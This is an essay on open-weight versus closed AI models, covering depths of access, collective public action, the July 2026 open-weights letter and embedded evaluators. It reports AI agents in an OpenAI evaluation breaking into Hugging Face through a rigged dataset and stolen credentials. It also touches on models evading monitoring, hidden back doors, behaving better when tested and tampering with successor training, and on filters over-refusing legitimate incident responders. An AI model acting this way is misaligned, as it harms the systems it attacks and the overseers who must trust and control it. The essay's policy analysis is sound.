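# Who needs access to AI? Open weights and collective interaction as protections against control

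## What access and collective interaction mean

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are produced by training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Some companies publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and let people use those models over the internet. People who fear domination by the owners of AI, or by AI itself, disagree about which arrangement is safer. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* (2026) recounts how the disagreement reached Washington in July 2026, when 25 companies signed a letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Other people doubt that holding or examining a model protects anyone, and look instead to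 what the public can do together.

Suppose a woman lives on a disability benefit, and the agency that pays it uses a company's model to pick out claims for review. The model flags hers. If she could download the model and knew the agency's instructions and cut-off score, she could run her claim through it, change one detail at a time, and perhaps learn what triggered the flag. But her payment would still depend on the copy the agency uses. An inspector who could examine the model might find that it marks down people with gaps in their work history, but somebody would still have to make the agency stop. She and other claimants could instead compare their letters, demand a say in the rules for flagging, or refuse together to supply the data the system needs. They could get the rule changed without anyone knowing why the model does what it does, though they could also fail if the agency has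 no reason to listen.

### Depths of access

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, place the ways of sharing a model on a scale from no outside access to complete release. The shallowest form open to the public is the chat app, where the user can only type and read. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, point out that an app can place hidden content filters between the user and the model, and that the underlying model can change without notice. The provider can also withdraw the user's account, a feature, or the version she is used to.

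A programming interface, or API, lets developers send requests to a model from their own software, so they can build a product on it or send it ten thousand questions overnight. Apps and APIs together make up interface access, and the provider has the same powers in both. Because it runs the model, it can block a user at any time or change the model without notice. Solaiman and colleagues list the power to block API users among the benefits, because it stops misuse, and unannounced model changes among the risks.

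Some providers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples. The customer gets to use a model that suits her task better, but the provider keeps it, so she loses the model if she loses her account. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) reports that OpenAI restricts what the examples may contain and requires customers to keep them on its servers.

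Inspection means examining a model's weights, internal activity, training or records, as opposed to only its answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, separate several kinds:

- Black-box access allows an auditor to put questions and read the outputs.
- White-box access opens up the weights and the activity inside the model, and lets the auditor fine-tune it.
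- "Outside-the-box" access covers the surroundings: training data, code, documentation, the company's own test results.

They also describe "de facto white-box" access, which matters a good deal for the argument over open weights. An inspector can run any analysis on the model through a controlled channel but cannot copy the weights. They say this still permits fine-tuning, study of the model's inner mechanisms, and attacks that require access to its internals. So an inspector doesn't need to possess the model, and the provider can end the access. Restricted access builds on this possibility by giving different people different depths of access, on conditions that the provider or the law sets.

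Papers define "grey-box" access differently, so the term alone gives little information about what an auditor could see or do. Casper and colleagues use it to mean a partial view of a system's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes fine-tuning in the term. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to logs, prompts and records of what the system did, with no view of the internals.

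Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machine, retrain it, remove its refusals and keep it permanently. Hosting sites can take their copies down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues see no way to recall the copies already made. Running a large model requires expensive hardware, however. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the graphics processors needed to run DeepSeek v3, a leading open-weight model of early 2025, cost about $256,000, not including servers. Small models derived from its sister model R1 would run on a personal computer. Someone who wants to run the large model can rent machines instead, but then depends on the company renting them out.

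The maker can also withhold its next model. Nobel and colleagues argue that nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3, because Meta published the weights without the training data. According to NDTV, Meta later kept its flagship Muse Spark closed when it launched the model in April 2026, then in August released a smaller open-weight model and promised Spark's weights as well. People who had built on Llama kept the models they had, but they had to wait for Meta to decide whether to release newer ones.

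A full release adds the training data and code. Someone with a full release and enough money can rebuild the model, change its design or develop it in a direction its maker never wanted. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. After the release, the maker can withdraw only its own further help.

Only this last depth comes close to open-source AI in the strict sense. People use the phrase for any model they can download, but most such models are only open-weight. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) ties the strict term to the freedoms to use, study, modify and share. Llama falls short because of its licence as well as its data. Version 3.2 came with a list of forbidden uses and excluded any company with more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta agreed. Open weights let someone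 worried about dependence leave the provider with a working model, while an open-source release also lets her, or more likely some well-funded group, continue developing it.

These depths of access are not strictly cumulative. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can examine all its weights and still know nothing about the company's internal test results, which an inspector with outside-the-box access may have read without seeing the weights.

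### Control through AI and control by AI

"Control" covers two fears. The first, control through AI, is that the companies, governments or individuals who hold powerful AI will use it to dominate people. *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project's note on how AI companies might govern themselves, reports that talks with company leaders and civil society groups revealed growing discomfort with the power AI gives to a few individuals. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing such concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a December 2026 essay in the Journal of Democracy, focuses on governments and presents open-weight models as a weapon for activists against authoritarian rule.

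Control by AI means humans losing influence to AI systems themselves, suddenly or gradually. It can happen without anyone acting maliciously. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a risk from malfunctions, separate from the risks of malicious use.

A protection against one of these may do nothing against the other, and may make it worse. A downloaded copy protects users against a company because the company cannot take it back. But that is a problem if the model can evade monitoring. Bengio and colleagues note that developers who build on open weights inherit such flaws, and that the maker cannot push a repair to every copy, as the host of a closed model can. However, a company that can shut off a misbehaving system can also cut off a critic's access.

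Much of the public dispute is about that switch. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that once a developer openly releases a model, "It's entirely out of your hands." NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reports that in November 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's AI chief, accused him of exaggerating the dangers to stay in control. Amodei says that Anthropic has never sought a ban on open weights. The two positions are compatible, since a central switch can help restrain a dangerous system and also give those who control it power over people. Which matters more depends on which danger one thinks is more likely.

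The two overlap in some cases. An inspector searching a model for dormant behaviour might find a back door that its maker planted or a tendency that nobody intended, and would search in much the same way for either.

### Using, modifying, inspecting, deciding

Depth of access describes what a person can reach, which is separate from what she does with it. The word "access" does not distinguish between four roles: using a model, modifying it, inspecting it, and deciding what it is for and whom it may affect. The open-source freedoms cover the first three and add sharing. They cover deciding only in the narrow sense that a person who holds a copy decides about that copy.

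Revolut, a European online bank, moved 2,000 of its engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. The bank gained independence from two suppliers, but its engineers were still using models their employer had chosen.

The ability to inspect a system is also separate from the power to make decisions about it. *AI Forensics* examines what each party can obtain after something has gone wrong with an AI system. Typically the model's owner can look at everything, the organisation that deploys the model has logs and prompts, and a regulator who arrives afterwards has only inputs and outputs. In the benefits case, the company would see the most, the agency a fair amount, the regulator little, and the claimant only a letter. Yet the regulator may be the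 only one with the legal power to halt the system over the others' objections.

People also use "democratising AI" to mean different things. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four aims. Democratising use means that more people can use the technology, and democratising development means that more people help to build and adapt it. Democratising profits means spreading the money, for example through taxes or a windfall clause, which commits a company to share profits above a very large threshold. Democratising governance means that more people take part in decisions about AI. Siddarth's *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, written for the Collective Intelligence Project, which she co-founded, gives the same list but replaces "profits" with "benefits". The change matters because benefits can be spread widely even when profits are not. In an interview with Seger,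 the podcaster Daniel Filan imagined everyone in the world paying GitHub $100 a year for its coding assistant, which would spread the benefits worldwide while GitHub kept all the profits.

Seger told Filan that the paper grew partly out of frustration with people who said they had democratised a model because they had open-sourced it. In the paper's scheme, open-sourcing is one way of sharing a model, and sharing models is one part of democratising development, which is only one of the four aims. (*Shared Code* puts open-source models under use instead, so the categories are not sharply divided.) The aims can also conflict. For example, a representative public body might decide after deliberation that a risky model should stay closed, which would advance the governance aim but set back the development aim.

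Seger and colleagues put governance first because somebody has to settle the trade-offs among the other three. That seems right, though it depends on there being a body whose decisions the companies have to follow. Restricting use also has a downside for governance. Seger agreed with Filan that the spread of ChatGPT had given people a better idea of what to ask of those who govern AI.

### Collective interaction

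Collective interaction means people acting together on an AI system or its provider without inspecting the system. It covers three activities: joint decisions, organised pressure and pooled observation. The term is a label of convenience, not the name of a field of study.

In a joint decision, people decide together how a system should behave or where an organisation may use it. The best-known instrument is the mini-public, a group chosen by lot to resemble the population. Its members learn about a question, deliberate and make recommendations. The Collective Intelligence Project has piloted "alignment assemblies" to bring public input into AI development, and Siddarth wants them to cover risk assessment, API access and the speed of deployment. *Shared Code* also proposes councils of experts and members of the public, which might hold a seat on a company's board, much as workers' representatives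 do in Germany. Such a council's decisions, the note says, "may or may not be binding." This matters because a company can ignore advice that isn't binding.

Organised pressure works by withholding something the provider needs, such as labour, business or data. Siddarth's proposal for data cooperatives is partly an example of this. If the people whose writing or records train a model owned that data jointly, they could set terms for its use or refuse it altogether. They could do this without understanding the model, but they would have to stay united, and the data would have to be hard to replace.

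Each user sees only a few of a system's answers, but many users who pool their observations may see a pattern. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, in part because it lets auditors easily query a system many times to see how it behaves in practice. A few thousand users who compare answers come close to such an audit. Casper and colleagues explain that black-box audits can mislead because the results depend on which inputs the testers think of, and because a developer who knows the tests can correct the answers to those inputs without fixing the underlying flaw. Developers may find it harder to prepare for scattered users than for a known auditor, but those users are no better at guessing the rare input that causes a failure.

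The three overlap, as when claimants compare letters, find a pattern and take it to the agency with a threat to go to the press. They differ in how much access they need. A mini-public can recommend a rule for a system that none of its members has used. People who pool observations of a chatbot need access to its interface, which the provider can take away. The claimants' access is more secure because the agency has to send them its decisions.

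### From OpenAI's founding to DeepSeek R1

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share any patents with the world and encourage its researchers to publish. In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that such openness could keep a small group from monopolising the benefits of AI, but could also tighten the race between developers and leave the leader less room to slow down for safety. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse, and released progressively larger versions until November. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied. Someone leaked them within about a week, and that July Meta let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights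 of R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, according to Bengio and colleagues. That August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

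## The case for giving everyone the weights

The case for open weights rests on an old idea about freedom. Political philosophers in the republican tradition hold that a person is unfree whenever someone else could interfere with her at will, even if he never does. A servant with a kind master still has a master. People who want everyone to hold the weights think that the makers of closed models are gaining this sort of power over their users, however well they behave. The argument runs roughly as follows:

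1. People will need powerful AI to live and work freely.
2. Whoever can withdraw or alter a thing that people need has power over them.
3. Only a copy in one's own hands is safe from withdrawal or alteration by someone else.
4. So the more widely people hold the weights, the harder it is for anyone to dominate them through AI.

Its defenders rarely set it out like this, and they lean on different parts of it.

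### Yeomen and serfs

The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, compares AI with railroads, oil and electricity, which changed who could take part in economic life as well as what people could produce. Jeremy Howard's argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) depends on how powerful AI becomes. If AI stops improving, he writes, tight control over it would be unnecessary but tolerable. He worries about tight control if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. People who want tight control worry about the same possibility, so one can accept their forecast and still oppose the control they propose.

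Konwinski's example of the power to alter is an Anthropic policy that let the company's models silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training rival systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested, but this didn't reassure him: "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make." Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* raises the same worry, comparing AI providers to a landlord who can change the terms at any time. Governments can be in the same position as other users, and Hindustan Times' *Why India and the Global South need open-source AI* equates the "digital sovereignty" that many of them now want with the open-source freedoms.

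The best-known statement of the claim about copies is Scott Alexander's, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be the user's property, and thinks they could determine whether people enter an age of AI as "free yeomen", small farmers who own their land, or as "corporate serfs". Ben Brooks makes a more legal version of the point in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He writes that a provider's promise of privacy or continued access gives the customer a "parchment guarantee", while someone who runs the model herself has a technical one.

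The word "only" is probably too strong. A law could require AI companies to serve every customer on equal terms, as many countries require of electricity companies. That would make it harder for a provider to cut her off, though she would depend on the courts to enforce the law. Alexander concedes that there are other ways to remain a yeoman, but calls them "fewer and harder". He is neutral about open weights. He doubts they will last, because he expects governments to ban them after the first disaster, but he thinks their supporters deserve the chance to prove him wrong.

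A copy of the weights protects only the person who has it. Howard makes the case for giving everyone a copy by considering what happens if access is restricted. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, any more than they could for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on that guarantee must therefore deny the public the full model and allow them only a narrow service. The company's own people keep the full model, which they can retrain and use to build the next one faster. Everyone who wants power then tries to get the same access. Rich organisations train their own models, criminals steal or bribe, and ambitious people look for jobs in the companies and government departments that have access. Restriction leaves the weights with the rich and the unscrupulous, while everybody else gets only what Howard calls narrow portals. He would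 rather give everyone the full model and rely on most people using it to create and to protect.

Howard's cost estimate is out of date. He put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, which he thought any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. Konwinski puts it in the billions, so fewer organisations can afford to train one than Howard expected. This worsens the concentration he feared, but it also weakens his claim that restriction is futile, at least against people who would have to train a model instead of stealing one.

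"Widely" is also ambiguous. It could mean that people run their own models, as Alexander's yeoman does, or that many independent organisations run open-weight models and compete for customers. The second is more realistic, given what the hardware costs. Most people would still depend on a provider, but they could choose which one. This is worth having, though it is a weaker kind of independence than the yeoman's, and writers who argue for open weights tend not to distinguish between the two.

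### What a copy is supposed to do

The simplest benefit of having a copy of a model's weights is that users can leave their current provider. Suppose a small law firm drafts its contracts with a closed model, and the provider triples the price or retires the version the firm relies on. If an open-weight model does the job nearly as well, the firm can switch to it. Often the firm won't need to switch, because a provider who knows that customers can leave has a reason to treat them better. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, advises developers to keep an open model ready even while they rely on a closed one. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

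Krikorian also explains why having the weights may not be enough. A layer of software between the user and the model, the "harness", determines what the model can access, remember and act on. If a firm's notes and settings are stored in the provider's harness, a free model elsewhere won't help it much. He compares this to farmers who bought their tractors outright and found that the manufacturer still controlled the software. He thinks power is moving from the model to this layer. If he's right, some of the fight over weights is misdirected, and someone who wants to be able to leave a provider should care at least as much about where her data is kept as about access to the weights.

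A copy of the weights also lets its holder alter a model that serves its maker's interests. For example, a farmers' cooperative might find that its advice model keeps recommending seed from a company the model's maker owns. Members with only an app could complain, but if the cooperative held the weights, an engineer could retrain the model on the members' own harvest records and check whether the preference had gone. The search company Perplexity did something similar with political content in February 2025, when it released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors.

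Brooks reports that by August 2025 developers had shared more than 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These counts show that people modify open-weight models in large numbers, but not how many of the modifications had anything to do with the maker's interests. Brooks presents the derivatives as a sign of experimentation, such as adapting a model to legal work or health care.

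Having the weights is also supposed to let people find faults that a maker hides or hasn't noticed. Brooks lists some that a buyer might want to rule out, such as repeating foreign propaganda, writing back doors into code, and encouraging self-harm. For example, a hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters could use the weights to test it overnight on fifty thousand invented patients, without the maker watching, and examine its internal activity as well as its answers. The hospital could then use the same copy it tested, whereas the provider of a closed model could replace it after the test.

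Open weights are harder to inspect than open-source software, although supporters often compare the two. Thousands of people can look for bugs in source code because programmers can read it. Nobody can read a file of weights in that way, and the maker of an open-weight model usually keeps back the training data that might explain a fault. A hospital with its own copy of the weights can test the model more thoroughly than a customer with only an interface, but it may still miss a well-hidden back door. It also can't use its copy to learn anything about the closed model that an insurer uses to reject its bills.

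The remaining use is self-defence. Howard thinks a society is safer when the people who protect it have tools as good as those of the people who attack it. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation imagines a dissident planning a protest on her laptop. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, her government can ask the company for them, and a spy or disloyal employee could steal them. She would also need a bank card that the company accepts, a requirement that Gladstein thinks shuts out billions of people. A model on her own machine avoids these problems. But Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants that activists need. The dissident gets privacy, which may well be what matters most to her, but she doesn't get tools as good as the state's.

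### Hugging Face, July 2026

The best recent example of self-defence comes from a much better equipped defender, Hugging Face, which runs the website where, according to Krikorian, two million open models are available. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its systems. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the incident had arisen during an evaluation of its own models. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account in an AI newsletter, the models uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands, collected credentials from one of Hugging Face's servers and reached its production database.

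Hugging Face's security team then had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyze, by SC Media's count. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the logs to leading models through commercial interfaces. The logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face doesn't name the models, but the newsletter account identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The company complained, as quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" while its own investigators were blocked.

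The team ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released the month before, on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to rebuild the timeline of the attack, work out which credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They report that this took hours instead of the usual days. Forkast adds that no attacker data or credentials left the company's systems. According to SC Media, Hugging Face's own monitoring system detected the attack and the team used the outside models for the analysis, although Fortune (2026) credited the Chinese model with the detection as well.

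This episode shows that a provider's safeguards can stop a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that an open-weight model can be good enough to use instead. It also fits Howard's account fairly well, since an AI company's own models carried out the attack while outsiders got the restricted service.

The Hugging Face case can't show how often such blocks happen, or that open weights were the only way around this one. A provider that had vetted Hugging Face beforehand might have lifted the block, and nobody has compared GLM 5.2 with a closed model running without safeguards on the same logs. Hugging Face also has engineers and hardware that most victims of an attack lack. GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, so a school or a small town probably couldn't have got it running the same day. The model was useful because it did not refuse to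 handle attack code, and that would help an attacker just as much. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, which seems sound.

### The letter of 24 July

Hugging Face was one of the 25 original signatories of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July against restrictions on open-weight models. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with advanced coding skills. A White House official claimed that Moonshot had distilled Kimi from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, meaning it had trained Kimi on Fable's answers. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) connects the letter to a report that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit the use of such models. Two days before the letter, according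 to The Indian Express, more than 200 startups had written to the administration that a ban would give the AI giants a monopoly. Nvidia's letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune.

Its signatories argue that if many organisations can build on advanced models, competition will spread the gains, whereas a few closed models leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers. On safety, they write that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that when everyone relies on the same few, each becomes a single point of failure. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it has released them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that governments should not prohibit open weights.

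The signatories' requests are narrower than the argument that everyone should have the weights. They want the US government to avoid premature restrictions, widen access to computing power and pay for shared datasets and testing tools. Signing did not commit anyone to publishing a model, which helps explain who could sign. On the day the letter came out, Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, observed that the three big absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were the closed-model companies with most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google had signed by the next day, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, and they could do so without opening their strongest models. Amazon and SpaceX also joined, and Microsoft's page for the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), puts the total at more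 than 270 by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign, and published its own position three days after the letter, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development*.

Most of the signatories stand to earn money from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run them, and Shepard points out that wider adoption would raise its sales. Microsoft and Amazon rent out machines, while software companies such as Box and ServiceNow can build products more cheaply if they don't have to pay a closed provider for every task. Even Konwinski has ties to two signatories, since he co-founded Databricks, which signed later, and Perplexity, which signed on the first day.

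The signatories' interests don't make their argument wrong. The closed companies have interests too, and Howard made much the same case three years before Kimi K3, against licensing proposals often written by people with ties to OpenAI or Google. But the signatories' interests do show in what they emphasise. They write at length about customers, costs and American leadership, and hardly at all about people subject to a model that someone else chose. Howard and Gladstein make the case better for readers who care about domination.

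### Who decides to release?

Konwinski complained that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make. That complaint applies just as well to a company that publishes its weights. Moonshot's managers decided on behalf of everyone that anybody could have Kimi K3. If a criminal uses a modified copy to break into a clinic's records, the patients will have had no say in the release, and Moonshot can't take it back. In this respect, publishing weights is a more final use of power than refusing access, because a provider can later reverse a refusal.

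Supporters can reply that a company that keeps its weights closed is also deciding for everyone, and that a release at least gives its recipients a choice. They can run the model, change it or leave it alone, whereas customers of a closed service can only take what the provider offers. Krikorian adds that the power to revoke access is less useful than it seems, because a company can use it only against its own customers, and the attackers whom Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears "were never customers". That is true of a hacker who already has a capable open-weight model, but less true of one who would otherwise need an account with a closed provider. Brooks grants that such providers can watch for malicious use and suspend the people responsible.

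The reply about choice is a good one for recipients, but it doesn't help the patients, who get no choice from the release and may be harmed by it. Franco Giandana Gigena (2026), a policy analyst at the digital rights organisation Access Now, argues in *Openness in AI development* that openness can increase people's agency over AI. Yet Access Now also insisted, in a statement on AI governance, that people need agency more than access. If agency includes being able to refuse a system, being able to download its weights can't provide that. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, is harsher, and sees the industry's rival letters about openness and safety as leading to the same future.

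Some supporters would change how release decisions are made. Brooks is willing, if necessary, to require developers of the most advanced models to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their reasons. The company would still decide, but others could examine its reasons. Konwinski wants a research commons, supported by public and philanthropic money, with enough computing power for scientists to work near the frontier without joining a private company. An institution with public duties might then make some of the release decisions, though he accepts that its budget would never match those of the largest companies.

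Until something like it exists, the supply of strong open-weight models depends on a few firms and sometimes on one person. Gladstein writes that Jensen Huang, who had promoted the July letter, resigned as head of Nvidia and later returned, and that while he was gone, people in the industry feared that Nvidia's and America's support for open weights might dwindle.

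## The case for open interfaces and restricted inspection

Most people who want to keep the strongest models' weights private think that nearly everyone needs to use AI, that a few people need to examine it, and that nobody outside the company needs their own copy of a model that could help someone start an epidemic. The woman appealing against her benefits decision needs a good model she can afford, preferably one that someone competent has checked. The weights would add little for her, since she probably couldn't run them, but a criminal with a rented server could do a great deal with them. This view accepts central control over access and tries to ensure that somebody oversees the people who have that control.

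### What a provider gives up

Suppose users discover that a hosted model will write working ransomware if they present the request as a homework exercise. The provider has several ways to respond:

- It can monitor requests, find the accounts that used the trick and see what they obtained.
- It can limit how many requests an account sends, or reserve the model's hacking skills for customers it has vetted.
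- It can update the model or its filters, so that the trick stops working for everyone.
- It can revoke the access of the people who abused it.
- It can withdraw the model altogether.

Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer loses all of these controls over any downloaded copy. The developer can still publish a repaired version, but Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) note in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that users don't have to install it, and that people who want to exploit the flaw have a reason not to.

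A release also makes earlier safety tests less useful. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Someone who had tested the original would have learned little about the altered version, or about the versions other people built from it. Keeping the weights private doesn't rule this out, since researchers have also removed protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning service. But the provider of a closed model can notice this and close the account.

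These controls burden honest users. A provider has to look at requests to monitor them, and the filters that stop criminals also stopped Hugging Face's investigators in July. The provider also has to use the controls well. OpenAI had all five over the models that broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in still happened. Supporters of closed weights therefore need to show that a provider could intervene, and they need some way for outsiders to find out whether it does.

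### Testing and tiers

Dario Amodei's position on open weights is milder than his critics make it sound. On 27 July 2026 he wrote on Anthropic's website that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build the strongest AI, which he thinks would be just as dangerous whether or not they published the weights. His second fear is misuse and serious alignment problems. He thinks open-weight models may carry more risk here because they are hard to monitor or put guardrails on, and nobody can withdraw them. But he argued that stopping US businesses from using them would not help, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

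He asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed." The tests would come before release and cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, and said that testing would have to be global to work. He agreed with much of Nvidia's letter but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

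Amodei didn't say what should happen to a model that fails the tests. The provider of a closed model could add stronger filters, restrict it to vetted customers and try again. Anyone can remove the filters from an open-weight model, so failing the same tests might keep it off the market permanently. A law that applied the same rules to open and closed models could therefore effectively ban the most capable open-weight models. Amodei might reply that this would be the right outcome if the tests showed real danger. He also mentions research on training methods that could make open weights safer.

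His critics still have some reason for suspicion. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), one of them, the Trump adviser David Sacks, says that scrutiny of open models could turn into regulatory capture, with safety rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but thinks that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced capabilities.

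Toh and Jain would decide more in advance, by sorting AI systems into three tiers. "AI for Learning" consists of deliberately limited models, which anyone may download and use anonymously. "AI for Exploration" is for researchers and businesses, who face registration and identity checks that get stricter as the models become more capable. The top tier, "Full-Scale Frontier AI", is open only to vetted organisations with a legitimate need. They would use it through a hosted service or a similar arrangement, with every use logged and no public downloads. A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared purpose and safety record. If these point to different tiers, the highest applies. Toh and Jain want an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to assign the tiers, since developers can't check themselves and legislation is slow.

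The scheme is clear, but it gives up part of the case for open interfaces. If only vetted organisations can use frontier models, ordinary people lose the use of those models as well as the weights. Systems with authority to act on their own for long periods would also tend towards the top tier, even if their other abilities were modest, and these could include coding agents that freelancers already use. In the benefits case, the claimant might have to prepare her appeal with a limited model while the agency used a much better one. Howard warned of something like this when he wrote that restriction would leave the public with narrow portals. Restricting only the weights of top-tier models, and letting everyone use the models through an interface, would fit the argument better.

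Seger and her co-authors look for less risky ways to get the benefits people hope for from open source, such as outside evaluation, faster progress and less concentrated control. They suggest releasing models in stages, giving researchers and auditors structured access, organising secure collaborations, and involving more people in developing, evaluating and governing AI. They concede that these alternatives have shortcomings, and add that a model too risky to release at first may become safe to release later, as society gets better at coping with the risks.

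These alternatives seem to work best for outside evaluation, since a researcher with the right access can do nearly everything she could do with her own copy of the model. They do less to spread control, because the provider usually still decides who gets access. Seger and her co-authors also recommend democratic oversight, which could spread control if the overseers had real power over the provider.

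### What inspectors need

In their 2024 audit paper, Casper and colleagues explain why inspectors need more than a model's answers. An auditor who can only ask questions might find that the benefits agency's system marks down people with gaps in their work history. But she can't test the system's parts separately to find the cause, and the model's explanation of its own answer may be wrong. With access to the weights, she can calculate which small changes to a claim are most likely to produce a bad result, which helps her find failures she would never have guessed. She can also fine-tune the model to check whether a dangerous skill is absent or just hidden. Even with this access, she may not be able to understand the model well.

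The timing of an inspection matters too. Outside evaluators have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model could do serious harm inside the company before any outsider hears of it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. *Model access for third-parties*, a July 2026 essay, warns that the gap between the models available to insiders and those available to outsiders might grow.

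A researcher who downloads a model can examine it for as long as she likes, but she can't learn from it how the company monitors its staff's use of AI or what its unreleased models are doing. An inspector inside the company could investigate both, which is a strong argument against relying on open weights alone.

Inspectors had some of this access before the autumn of 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But the terms varied. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its account of the work.

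### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same for his company. Later that month, several large US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

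The terms took longer to settle. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

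On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six members, with office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged communications or certain details of how the models are built. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can require redactions in a few categories fixed beforehand. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

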